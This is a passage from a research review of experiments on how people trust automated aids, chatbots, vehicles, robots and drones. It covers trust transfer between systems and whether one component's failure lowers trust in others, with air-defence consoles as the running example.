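| Device fails | 4.8 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Device gives information | 5.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Device decides or acts | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.1 |

Students trusted the working devices more than the failing ones, while cadets' trust in the two did not differ significantly. Cadets did distinguish sharply between devices that inform and devices that decide. Their trust was lowest, at 2.7, for medical devices that act on their own, such as pacemakers. If serving operators thought the same way, they would start with more trust in a console that labels aircraft than in one that chooses targets.

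Pak and colleagues suggest that cadets treat automation as a teammate, and that military culture teaches them to trust teammates. They suggest that the low trust in decision-making devices may come from cadets' exposure to combat training systems with grave consequences. The survey tested neither explanation. Within each field, it also used a different product for each combination of reliability and function, so some of the averages may reflect opinions about particular products, such as pacemakers or GPS. But this cannot easily explain why cadets and students reacted differently to the same stories. The stronger reason for caution is that the cadets were young and only read about household products, without operating anything or facing any risk.

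### Why the experiments disagree

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies comparing AI with humans, with 82,078 participants in total, to test explanations for people's preferences statistically. It reports differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. In all other settings they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means about 69% of people rating a human would give a higher score than the average score for an AI.

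Detecting a camouflaged soldier calls for no personal treatment, so high initial trust in Dzindolet's aid fits this account if students thought a computer would be good at the task. The chemical-container task is harder to explain because it was also impersonal and visual, yet people preferred the human. They may not have believed that software was better at it than an experienced colleague. The meta-analysis cannot settle this because, according to MIT Sloan, a separate group of coders judged how capable AI would seem in each study, and the participants' own views could have differed.

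*AI aversion or appreciation?* also found that people favoured AI more when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. This matches the older contrast between students who said they trusted an aid and students who declined to be paid according to its answers. People also favoured AI more when separate groups judged the AI and the human than when the same people judged both. Someone who sees only the AI has no human expert to compare it with.

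*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades of consumer research, found that people were slightly averse to AI on average (*d* = −0.21). The aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent years, especially in judgements of competence, and growing everyday experience of AI may be one reason. It was also smaller in more realistic studies. Reactions were more negative in transport and public safety than in business, which could make air defence a less favourable setting than these averages suggest. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative reactions to robots, whereas *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that people favoured physical robots more than intangible algorithms.

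Some of the sharp losses of trust may be due to the kind of error people saw. According to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), laboratory experiments found that people assume the same tasks are hard for AI as for humans. They therefore read too much into an AI's failure at a task people find easy, even though the AI may be good at the job overall. Some of the soldiers in the Fort Sill pictures were easy to see, so a student who watched the aid miss one might reasonably but wrongly have dismissed it. But the errors in Berlin were also obvious, and people there forgave software as readily as they forgave humans.

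### First encounters with AI chatbots

The newest experiments let people argue with the adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of their answers with an adviser. In one experiment, 263 American adults recruited online each had either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant as their adviser. Both kinds of adviser were told to argue for a given answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the adviser disagreed with people on the first question, the AI changed their minds 83% of the time and the human did so 50% of the time.

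By the fifth question, an AI that had always been correct persuaded participants 90% of the time, not significantly more than at the start. For an AI that had been right only half the time, the rate fell to 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and people lose it rather than build it up, which resembles what Dzindolet's students did with the contrast detector. But participants heard only that they would talk to "an advisor", so beliefs about machines can't explain their first response. The human advisers were also ordinary participants who had to argue against their own original answer about half the time, which made them closer to Rieger's novice than to the expert.

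Much of the initial effect came from the conversation. In another of the experiments, some participants saw only a line stating which answer was correct according to the "LLM Assistant" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). On the first question where it disagreed with them, about 30% of those who later learned the right answers changed their minds, compared with 61% to 74% of those who had a conversation. Even 30% is a fairly large share, because these participants had been confident in their original answers. A console that shows "hostile" beside a track also gives only a verdict, so the figures for conversation probably overstate how readily an operator would defer to it.

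Whether people corrected their trust depended on being told the right answers. After four conversations with feedback, 67% of people let an AI that had always been right talk them out of a correct answer, compared with 21% for an AI that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Air-defence operators who seldom find out what an aircraft was are closer to the group without feedback.

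## Experiments in which people use one system and then another

The experiments in the previous section show how much people trust an automated adviser when they first use it, but not how much of that trust comes from earlier systems, because the researchers did not control which systems participants had used before. A few researchers have given people two systems in turn, mostly automated vehicles and robots, and tested whether the first affected trust in the second.

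### How to isolate the effect of an earlier system

Suppose an army wants to know whether good experience with its old air-defence console raises operators' trust in the new one. Comparing veterans of the old console with recruits would not answer the question, because veterans also know more about aircraft, have more confidence in their own judgement, and have chosen to stay in a job that involves working with machines all day.

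A better experiment would take people who have used neither console and randomly assign them to one of two versions of the first. The versions look the same, but one labels 98% of aircraft correctly and the other only 80%. Everyone then moves to the same new console and rates their trust in it before it labels its first aircraft, and again as they use it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in age, confidence and liking for machines, and both have had the same practice at reading the screen. If the group that used the more accurate version trusts the new console more, the first console's accuracy is the only systematic difference that could explain it.

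A third group, which practises the task without any automation, would show whether the good console raised trust or the bad one lowered it. Varying how much the two consoles look alike would test whether similarity matters, as trust transfer theory predicts. The researchers would also need to keep measuring trust until the groups' ratings converged, because a difference that disappears after ten aircraft matters much less than one that lasts for months. None of the experiments below has all these features.

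### Drivers who met a better or worse system first

A driving experiment at the University of Iowa comes closest to this design. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues (*Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, 2016) put 20 people aged 18 to 55 in a real car inside a moving dome, with the road projected all around them. After seven minutes of practice, each person drove twice on a simulated motorway for half an hour. The car steered and braked by itself while the driver answered trivia questions on a tablet.

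The more capable version of the automation handled roadworks, missing lane markings and a sharp curve without help. The less capable version gave the driver ten seconds' warning to take over in each of these situations. Both versions required the driver to take over for a slow vehicle ahead and at the motorway exit. Ten randomly assigned drivers started with each version. Even the less capable version always gave a warning, so drivers saw its limits without seeing it make a dangerous mistake.

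In a 2017 conference paper, Schwarz and colleagues studied drivers who used two versions of a system that was new to them, one on each of two drives. A screen in the car asked the drivers 18 times how comfortable they felt, and the team used comfort as a stand-in for trust. They found that the order of the drives had no significant effect on how comfort developed. Some drivers were comfortable from the start, some became comfortable after a few ratings, and others kept gaining comfort through both drives. The version they used first did not predict which pattern they followed.

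The order did affect drivers' behaviour. After each takeover, a signal showed that they could hand control back, and they took 5.3 seconds on average to do so. With the less capable version, drivers who met the slow vehicle on their first drive took longer to hand back control than those who had already completed a drive with the better version. The first group also steered less steadily where the lane markings were missing. In a 2019 journal article, the team concluded that trust formed during the first drive affected behaviour in the second. The effect was stronger among drivers over 25, and strongest among the women in that group.

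Practice could explain much of this. Drivers who used the less capable version second had already spent half an hour in the simulator with the same controls. That practice would be expected to steady their steering, and they may have completed the handover faster only because they knew the procedure. To separate trust from practice, some drivers would have had to use the less capable version twice. The team also tested many measures in several situations, with only ten drivers in each group, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

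It also isn't clear that the drivers thought they were using two systems. The car, the display and the button stayed the same throughout, so drivers may have seen a single system that worked better on one drive than on the other. The aid in Holland and Neyedli's experiment similarly became more or less accurate as participants used it.

### From one vehicle to another

Experiments with visibly different machines avoid that ambiguity. In *Multi-device trust transfer*, Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022) showed computer-generated videos to 600 people in Japan, recruited online and about 40 years old on average. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether they trusted a device and whether they expected it to succeed at its task. Half rated a self-driving truck that had to park, and the other half rated a drone that had to carry luggage through a city. They all then watched a small self-driving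 car park between traffic cones without hitting any, and rated the truck or drone again before seeing it do anything.

After people watched the car, both ratings rose as much for the drone as for the truck. One participant expected the drone to do well "because the parking was smooth". Soh and colleagues, by contrast, had found that trust transferred more between similar tasks. Okuoka and colleagues suggest that transfer between devices may be too weak for similarity to make a visible difference. They also note that some participants thought of parking and flying as two kinds of automated driving.

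The overall rise is less convincing than it looks because every participant watched the car succeed, so no group rated the truck or drone twice without seeing the car in between. Ratings can rise when people answer the same question again, perhaps because they have become used to the material or guessed what the researchers hope to find.

In the same experiment, a third of the participants saw a cartoon character float above the car and then move to the second device. Another third saw a separate character on each device, each with its own name, colour and voice, and the rest saw no character. General trust in the second device rose less when the devices had separate characters than when they shared one. Repetition cannot explain this difference, because both groups answered the same questions twice.

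The effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in how much trust changed, and it did not extend to people's expectations of success at the task. Neither group differed significantly from the participants who saw no character. Still, the result suggests that people carry over more trust when they think they are dealing with the same agent. Operators might therefore carry more trust over to a new console if it kept the old one's name and voice alerts than if it replaced them, even if the software was equally new in both cases.

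In *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, Hunter, Ulwelling and colleagues (2023) had 48 participants from in and around San Jose, California, ride in two simulated vehicles while wearing a virtual-reality headset and sitting on a moving platform. One was an automated car, and the other was a small automated vehicle that carried one person along the sidewalk among pedestrians. Half the participants used the car in the morning and the sidewalk vehicle in the afternoon, and the others did the reverse, with a three-hour gap between sessions. Each session had three drives, and the later ones included situations such as jaywalking pedestrians and a traffic light about to change. Participants had said beforehand whether they preferred a defensive or an aggressive driving style, and both vehicles drove in that style.

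The questionnaire covered the vehicle's reliability, its predictability, the intentions of its developers, the person's readiness to trust it, and overall trust. To test for transfer, the researchers compared people who met the sidewalk vehicle first with people who had already ridden in the car. Only trust in the developers' intentions differed, and only among people who preferred defensive driving. In this group, the average rating of the developers before the first sidewalk drive was 6.6 points for people who had ridden in the car and 5.7 for those who had not. By the last drive the gap had narrowed to 0.6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

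Even this result may be due to chance. The researchers compared six people with 12, and repeated the comparison for five aspects of trust, at four points in the session, for each of two driving styles. Two of these 40 tests were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. An earlier analysis of some of the same participants had suggested a different effect, that people who preferred aggressive driving rated the sidewalk vehicle as more reliable after using the car. That group showed no significant transfer when all the participants were included.

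In interviews, however, 13 of the 24 participants who started with the car said that their trust had carried over to the sidewalk vehicle, and four said that it had not. Some had assumed that both vehicles had the same maker, and one reasoned that "the same people are developing this one". Another said that the vehicles felt like "two completely different tasks". The assumption of a common maker fits the questionnaire result about developers and the survey by Cui and colleagues, in which trust in a car brand predicted trust in its imagined self-driving car. The interviews are weaker evidence that trust changed, since participants could only guess how they would have felt about the sidewalk vehicle if they had never used the car.

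The experiment also measured initial trust instead of default trust. Before the first ratings, the experimenters told everyone that the vehicle's hardware and software were 100% reliable, so experience with the car may have added little. Even so, 17 of the 33 people who described how they felt at the start of the morning session said they had distrusted the vehicle, and 12 said they had trusted it.

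### The same robot in a new place

Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024), in *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*, kept the same robot but changed its environment and task. One might expect trust to carry over more easily here than between two consoles, because people know they are dealing with the same robot.

In the first of three studies, 26 people entered a virtual spaceship and spent three minutes telling a robot which damaged tubes to repair. They then moved to a virtual warehouse, where the robot stood still. Another 25 people went to the warehouse without working with the robot first. Everyone rated, from 1 to 5, how capable the robot would be at each of ten warehouse tasks and how much they would trust it with each one. They also chose which tasks to give the robot, believing they would have to do the rest themselves.

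Working with the robot made no significant difference to average trust, with a median of 3.4 for those who had done so and 3.3 for the others, and it did not change how many tasks people gave the robot. The one exception was fixing broken equipment, where median trust was 3.5 among those who had worked with the robot and 2 among those who had not. Law and colleagues point out that the first group had seen a welding tool come out of the robot's body, while the second group had no way of knowing it was there. The first group may have carried over knowledge of the tool without changing their general opinion of the robot. Likewise, something specific that an operator learned on an old console could raise their trust in a new console for one kind of aircraft.

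People may already expect robots to work well, so seeing one do so may not change their trust. To test this, Law and colleagues gave 29 new participants a faulty robot. During training it misheard where to go, reported a damaged tube as undamaged, got its welder stuck and announced a repair it had already finished. Average trust in the warehouse was still almost the same, with a median of 3.35. The median for fixing broken equipment was 3, higher than among people who had never seen the robot weld.

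Two features of the study weaken this evidence against transfer. The robot recovered from each error within moments and then worked properly for the three-minute task, so participants may have decided that it was a good robot despite its early errors. The researchers also recruited these participants after the first study, instead of assigning people at random to a working or a faulty robot.

In the third study, 52 people watched online videos of the robot doing one warehouse task and rated their trust in it for another. They did this for four pairs of tasks and also judged how similar the tasks in each pair were. Overall, similarity was unrelated to trust. When the tasks seemed more similar, trust was higher for 12 people and lower for 23, while the other 17 showed no relationship. Law and colleagues conclude that trust transfer depends on the individual and follows no general pattern.

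Four pairs of tasks give little basis for inferring how a person thinks, because four ratings can easily slope up or down by chance. The participants also gave no ratings before the videos, so a low rating may only mean that the second task looked difficult. Soh and colleagues measured how much trust changed after a demonstration, which is a better test of transfer. Their finding that similarity matters is therefore compatible with Law and colleagues' finding.

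### Small samples, practice and self-selection

Most of these experiments had too few participants to detect a moderate effect. The third column below gives the smallest true difference that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting, in Cohen's *d*, as in the previous section. The figures are rough and assume a simple comparison of two averages.

| Experiment | Groups compared | Difference it could reliably detect | Other possible influences | Time followed |
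|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz and colleagues | 10 drivers who began with the better automation, 10 with the worse | 1.3 | Practice in the simulator | A half-hour drive |
| Okuoka and colleagues | 300 people who rated a truck, 300 a drone | 0.2 | Differences between the two tasks | A few minutes |
| Hunter and colleagues | 6 people who had used the car, 12 who had not | 1.5 | Practice in the simulator | One afternoon session |
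| Law and colleagues, first study | 26 people who had worked with the robot, 25 who had not | 0.8 | Knowledge of the robot's tools | A few minutes |

One of the larger effects in the meta-analyses described earlier, people's preference for humans over AI in unfavourable settings, had a size of 0.5. Except for the one by Okuoka and colleagues, the experiments in the table could easily have missed an effect of that size. The other three found no significant difference, but this rules out little more than a very large effect of the first system.

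The experiments are also short. Nobody used the first system for much more than half an hour, and none of the researchers followed participants beyond the same day. Only Hunter and colleagues left a gap of hours between the two systems. Their participants' higher trust in the developers, if it was real, lasted through that gap and then shrank as they used the second vehicle.

People use systems in ordinary life for much longer than in an experiment, but researchers don't control who has that experience. *Does prior experience influence trust in novel automation systems?* (2023) also describes 48 people who used an automated car and a sidewalk vehicle a few hours apart, apparently in the same experiment. It reports that some aspects of trust varied with participants' earlier experience of driver-assistance features in ordinary cars. But people who already trust automation may be more likely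 to buy a car with these features and use them, in which case their trust led to the experience.

In *Trust And Prior Experience In Human-Robot Interaction*, Sanders, MacArthur and colleagues (2017) expected people who had interacted with robots before to trust a robot more after watching it complete a task, and to distinguish less between a robot and a human doing the same job. The results went in the expected direction, though not all of them were statistically significant. If the experienced participants had sought out robots, they may have trusted robots more before they had any experience with them. An army that asked for volunteers to try a new console would have the same problem, since the volunteers would probably be the operators who had the best experience with the old one.

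### When the first system becomes a benchmark

An experiment might find no transfer because its sample is small, or because a first system can affect trust in two opposite ways. One is a contrast effect, in which a good first system makes the second look worse. Similarly, people who have just seen pictures of extremely large animals tend to judge other animals as smaller than they otherwise would. The other is assimilation, in which a judgement moves towards whatever came before it, so trust in a good first system raises trust in the second. Most of the experiments above looked for assimilation.

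Whether assimilation or contrast occurs may depend on how much people already know about what they are judging. *Contrast and assimilation effects on consumers' trust in internet companies* found signs of both in an online shopping experiment. An unfamiliar company could gain trust when its link appeared among links to familiar companies, which is assimilation. Inexperienced shoppers, at least, could also trust a familiar company more when it appeared among unfamiliar ones, which is contrast. If operators judge consoles in a similar way, the old console's reputation would help the new one at first, and operators would later use the old console as the standard for judging the new one.

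A simple formula shows what would follow. Let *o* be the percentage of aircraft that the old console labelled correctly and *n* the percentage for the new one. If *a* is the strength of assimilation and *c* the strength of contrast, the operator's estimate of the new console's reliability is

estimate = *n* + (*a* − *c*)(*o* − *n*)

In this example with invented numbers, the new console is right 90% of the time. Contrast has a constant strength of 0.3, while assimilation starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.1 as the operator gets to know the console.

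| Old console's record | Estimate during the first shifts | Estimate after long use |
|---|---|---|
| 98% correct | 94% | 88.4% |
| 82% correct | 86% | 91.6% |

Operators from the better console start with an estimate eight points higher than the other group's and end with one about three points lower. In between, when assimilation has also fallen to 0.3, both groups give the same estimate. A researcher who measured trust only then would conclude that the old console made no difference. Repeated measurements would reveal the reversal, which is another reason to follow operators for longer than a day.

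There is little direct evidence of contrast effects between automated systems. In *Impact of the Contrast Effect on Trust Ratings and Behavior with Automated Systems*, Rice, Trafimow and colleagues (2008) showed people images with good or bad examples before a task. The images changed participants' trust ratings and altered their behaviour "for an extended period of time". They had no effect on a visual search task that did not involve trusting automation, so the effect on trust was probably not just due to a change in attention. But participants only looked at images and did not use an earlier system, so their experience was quite different from that of an operator who has spent years on another console.

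People may also compare a system's performance with their own. In the picture-memory experiment described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that an error by the aid reduced trust slightly more when the participant had succeeded without help, although the difference was only marginally significant. An operator who is good at reading raw radar returns might therefore judge a new console's errors more harshly than a novice would, regardless of what the old console was like.

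Two experiments at an engineering college in Israel, published in 2020, tested how earlier experience affects reliance on a decision aid. Students played a beer retailer in a computer game and decided each day how much stock to order, balancing storage costs against shortages. The aid was a written formula that students applied themselves with a calculator, so using it took effort as well as trust. The researchers measured reliance by how far each order differed from the quantity the formula recommended, and did not ask students about trust.

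In the first experiment, 73 students played two sessions of 30 simulated days. The researchers gave one group the formula at the start, gave a second group the formula halfway through, and gave the third none. In the second session, orders differed from the formula by an average of 4.2 units in the first group, 8.5 in the second and 14.0 in the third. The researchers concluded that the second group had learned from a session without help that they could manage alone, which made them less willing to use a laborious aid. The averages fit this explanation, but the difference between the two groups with the formula was not statistically significant, and the first group had also had an extra session to practise using it.

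The second experiment, with 91 other students, came closer to a change of system. One group used the laborious formula in the first session and received a simpler one for the second. Another group received only the simple formula, also for the second session, and a third had no aid. The researchers expected the simple formula to appeal more to people who had struggled with the laborious one. However, the first group's orders differed from those given by the simple formula by an average of 13.5 units, compared with 4.4 in the group that had seen only the simple formula. This difference was the opposite of what they had predicted, but it was not statistically significant either.

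The students who had learned the laborious formula seem to have kept using it. The researchers attribute this to the sunk cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because one has already put time or money into it. This didn't harm the students' results, since both groups with a formula had the same average costs, about a quarter lower than those of students with no aid. People can therefore rely little on a second system because they are attached to the first, even if they don't distrust the second. After the army removes a console, its operators can still use the checks and shortcuts that worked on it.

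## Experiments on whether one system's failure lowers trust in others

An air-defence console usually combines several automated aids on one screen. One might label aircraft, another predict where they are heading, and another rank them by threat. When the labels prove unreliable, some operators will keep using the predictions because those have been good so far. This is component-specific trust, in which a person judges each component on its own record. Other operators will start to doubt everything on the screen. This is system-wide trust, in which a person treats several components as one, so a fault in one lowers trust in all.

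System-wide trust matters for default trust because an operator who lets one component's failure lower their trust in the others may also judge a new console by the failures of other machines. Most of the experiments use components that people operate side by side. In others, people read that one system has failed and then say what they think of a different one.

### Early evidence for each view

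In 1996, Muir and Moray reported two experiments using a simulated industrial process that participants could control by hand or leave to automation. When participants came to distrust one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of that component less, but their distrust did not extend to an independent component in the same system or to other systems. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes a similar, earlier finding from Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurizing plant, where one of three subsystems occasionally failed while the other two worked perfectly, and trust in one could change without affecting trust in the others.

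Aviation tasks produced the opposite result. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people watched two gauges for faults during a simulated drone flight while keeping a marker on a moving target. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of the whole system's reliability.

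If people simply average in this way, the damage should shrink as the number of components grows. Suppose one of *k* aids has reliability *r*, the others are perfect, and people use all of them equally often. The single estimate is then

perceived reliability = (*k* − 1 + *r*) / *k*

If one aid is right 70% of the time and the others are always right, average reliability is 85% for two aids, 92.5% for four and about 96% for eight. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) note in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that the faulty aid made up half of the system in the two-gauge experiments, which may have made it unusually influential.

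The effect remained in later experiments with more gauges. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. Information about the aids and feedback on their performance helped participants do the task better, but how often they agreed with each aid still showed largely system-wide trust.

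*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports an experiment with eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right. The faulty aid either gave false alarms or missed real faults. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the perfect aids, but false alarms had the larger effect. A console that repeatedly flagged airliners as hostile might therefore reduce trust in its other functions more than one that failed to flag real threats.

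### One faulty drone among four

In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, Shaw (2022) tested the effect in a task closer to military work. The US Air Force funded the research, which ran from 2015 to 2019 at George Mason University. Each of 161 students supervised four simulated drones that flew themselves to targets on a map. Software then labelled the vehicle in a photograph of the target as "enemy" or "friendly". The student could look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the software's answer without looking.

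The first drone's identifications were right only 70% of the time for some students and always right for the rest. The other three drones never made a mistake. Some students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and got feedback after every response, while the others got no accuracy information or feedback.

Students with a faulty drone and no information gave all four drones about the same trust ratings and checked them about equally. Students with a faulty drone who had the information matched their trust more closely to each drone's accuracy. But this barely improved their performance, which followed a similar pattern to the uninformed students'.

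*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that when one drone was inaccurate and students had performance information, they rated the three perfect drones as less trustworthy. They were also more likely to check the software's answers, spent longer doing so, and made more mistakes.

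People can evidently fall somewhere between judging each drone separately and treating all four alike. One way to express this is

estimate for a drone = (1 − *w*) × its own record + *w* × the average record of all four

where *w* is 0 for purely component-specific trust and 1 for purely system-wide trust. If *w* is 1, the student expects every drone to be right 92.5% of the time. If *w* is 0.3, the student expects about 98% from the perfect drones and 77% from the faulty one. The informed students' ratings fit a value between the two extremes.

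The uninformed students' results are harder to interpret. These students could discover an error only by looking at a photograph, and then had to remember which drone had sent it. A student who knew that some identifications were wrong, but not which drone had made them, had good reason to trust all four equally. This explanation does not apply to the informed students, so the smaller effect among them is better evidence that distrust spreads from one drone to the others.

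Jackson (2026) ran the most recent of these experiments, also with drones, for a master's thesis at Old Dominion University, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*. Participants monitored two drones flying to their destinations while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. One drone was perfectly reliable, and the other was reliable 60% of the time for some participants and 90% for others. The less reliable drone lowered participants' trust in the perfectly reliable one and their use of it. Few experiments on whether trust carries over between systems have found a change in behaviour as well as in ratings.

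### When people can tell the components apart

Making components look different does not seem to be enough to stop a loss of trust from spreading between them. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Kluck and others in which half of the participants supervised four similar drones, while the other half supervised drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Both groups showed system-wide trust. Participants probably noticed the differences but still thought of each machine as a drone like the others.

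Lopez and colleagues therefore tried giving the components different voices. Their 82 students, about 19 years old on average, used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house. They could set each room themselves with a slider or leave it to a voice assistant. For half the students, one assistant controlled all the rooms. For the others, each room had its own assistant with a different name and voice. The lights worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, the living-room automation failed 40% of the time, while the other rooms kept working perfectly. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

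| Room | One voice: before faults | One voice: after faults | Four voices: before faults | Four voices: after faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell only in the living room, as the researchers had predicted. The small declines in the other rooms were not statistically significant. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose by 17 to 23 points. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because a fault in one room changed trust in the others. But trust moved in the opposite direction from that in the drone experiments, and the result looks more like the contrast effect described in the previous section, in which a poor system makes another look better. Lopez and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Ross in which a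 reliable component also gained trust when paired with an unreliable one.

The students may instead have been correcting a low starting estimate, since they at first gave perfect automation fewer than 50 points. But this does not explain why the four-voice group, which saw the same perfect performance in the other three rooms, did not make the same correction.

Voices had less effect on behaviour. Overall, students used the living-room automation less after it became faulty and used the other rooms' automation more. Most of the increase came from the one-voice group. For example, that group's use of the bedroom automation rose from 35% to 51% of trials, while the four-voice group's use fell from 38% to 35%. However, the difference between the groups' patterns of use was not statistically significant.

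The smart home also made faults unusually easy to locate because the assistant announced each failure and named the room, whereas a console that mislabels an aircraft does not announce the error. The students had no time limit and were very confident that they could set the lights themselves. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the lack of pressure may matter, because many of the experiments that found system-wide trust imposed time limits or extra tasks. People under such pressure may not have enough attention left to keep track of each aid separately. An operator tracking dozens of aircraft would be under similar pressure.

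Component-specific trust may also depend on how long people use a system. In most of these experiments, participants use the automation for less than an hour. Lopez and colleagues found only three that ran over several days, two of them by Lee and Moray. All three are among the few that found component-specific trust. Perhaps people first judge the system as a whole and later learn to judge its parts separately. But Lee and Moray's plant also differed from the aviation tasks in other ways, so the comparison does not establish whether time made the difference.

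Swarms are an extreme case because one person cannot keep track of each of hundreds of small robots. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues had 23 adults watch a simulated swarm of 256 robots search for targets. A minute into each trial, between 5% and 50% of the robots degraded. Participants, who earned ten cents for each target found, could then redirect the swarm once. Their average rating of the swarm's trustworthiness was 3.67 out of 5 when 5% of the robots degraded and 3.09 when half did, but the decline was not statistically significant. The COVID-19 pandemic had cut recruitment short, leaving too few participants to detect a small effect.

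In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people who only watched recordings were less willing to rely on swarms with more degraded robots. That may be reasonable, since a swarm that has lost half its robots may find fewer targets. In a later online experiment, people still intended to rely less on more degraded swarms after the analysis controlled for how many targets each swarm found. This is closer to system-wide trust, because the failed robots lowered trust by more than the swarm's results could explain.

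### Failures people only read about

Before using a new console, an operator may hear that another army's AI has failed. Several experiments simulate this with short written stories. In one, Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped because of an automation failure, and others read the story without the failure. Participants then rated their trust in the mask system, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screen. A second experiment gave 120 people a story about a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light.

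In both stories, people who read about the failure also trusted the other devices less. The published test statistics imply that average trust across all five devices fell by about 1.5 standard deviations in the flight story and 1.4 in the car story. These large effects include the drop in trust in the failed device, so they probably overstate how much distrust spread to the others. Some of the spread may also be reasonable, because the same airline maintains the masks and the landing gear, and a failure of one could be a sign that it maintains both badly.

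Rice and colleagues also looked for traits that made people more prone to lose trust in the devices that had not failed. Age, gender, income and experience with automated devices did not predict it. The only predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which accounted for 21% of the variation in the flight story and 18% in the car story. This result is not very informative, because the question nearly asks people whether they lose trust after failures. Each experiment's analysis included only the 50 or 60 people who had read about a failure, so it could have missed a modest benefit of experience.

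Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied separate AI systems in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), whereas the devices in the stories above belonged to the same vehicle. In 13 experiments, 3,724 participants learned that an AI or a person working for the government had made a mistake, then judged whether a different AI or person would fail too. The settings included disability and unemployment benefits, fraud detection and consumer complaints, and some experiments used real news articles. The researchers also describe a real case in which an Arkansas system wrongly cut disabled people's hours of care.

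People generalized more from one AI to another than from one person to another, an effect that Longoni and colleagues call algorithmic transference. They attribute it to people seeing AI systems as much alike, just as people tend to see members of other social groups as more alike than members of their own. In a preliminary survey, 300 people rated how far they belonged to the same group as various AIs and human workers, averaging 1.9 out of 7 for the AIs and 5.3 for the humans. This shows that people see AIs as an outside group, but not that they see AIs as alike. Two later experiments provide better evidence for the explanation. One measured how similar people thought the members of each group were, and the other drew attention to differences among them.

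*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) repeated the main comparison in four experiments in different settings and again found that people generalized more from AI errors than from human ones. It proposes a different cause: people think AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. If people distrust a new console because they think all AI is alike, an instructor could explain that another company built it with different data. But if the reason is that they think AI never learns, it might help more to show that its makers have corrected the error. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier work by Berger and others that gives this second approach some support. It found that people kept relying on an algorithm after an error if the algorithm could learn, though it concerned trust in the algorithm that had made the error, not in a different one.

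People can draw wider conclusions from a machine's failure without blaming the machine more. Longoni and colleagues describe studies in which people felt less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, and were more forgiving of a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm. An operator might excuse another army's console for a fatal error because it had no intentions, and still expect the new console to make the same error.

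### Errors that a person would not make

How much people generalize from an error also depends on the kind of error. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, people assumed that the same tasks are hard for AI and humans, so they took a failure on an easy task as a sign that the AI was poor overall.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the operator thinks there is an 80% chance that the new console is good (it labels 95% of aircraft correctly) and a 20% chance that it is poor (it labels only 70% correctly). The operator therefore expects it to be right 90% of the time. The console then labels an airliner on a scheduled route as hostile, a mistake a trained person would almost never make.

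If the console's errors are unrelated to what people find difficult, a good console will be wrong about an aircraft that people find easy 5% of the time, and a poor console 30%. By Bayes' rule, one such error lowers the chance that the console is good from 80% to 40%, and its expected reliability to 80%. But an operator who assumes that aircraft easy for people are also easy for the console might put those error rates at 1% and 20%. The same error then lowers the chance that the console is good to about 17%, and its expected reliability to 74%.

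A machine-learning console could easily provoke this reaction, since it may fail on aircraft that look ordinary to a person but differ from its training examples. The laboratory findings cover how people judge an AI's overall ability from its performance on one task, not how they judge other AIs. But if people also see AI systems as alike, a single strange error could lower trust in several of them.

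### How far the stories apply to operators

Someone who reads a short story about a failed AI has no training on the second system, no task to do with it, and nothing at stake in whether their judgement is right. The story is almost the only information they have, so it is bound to influence their judgement strongly. The Beta model from earlier could count a failure elsewhere as half a failure of the new console.

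| Person | Expected reliability before hearing of the failure | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reader with no relevant experience | 50% | 40% |
| Operator who sees a slight resemblance to the old console (*s* = 0.1) | 94% | 92% |
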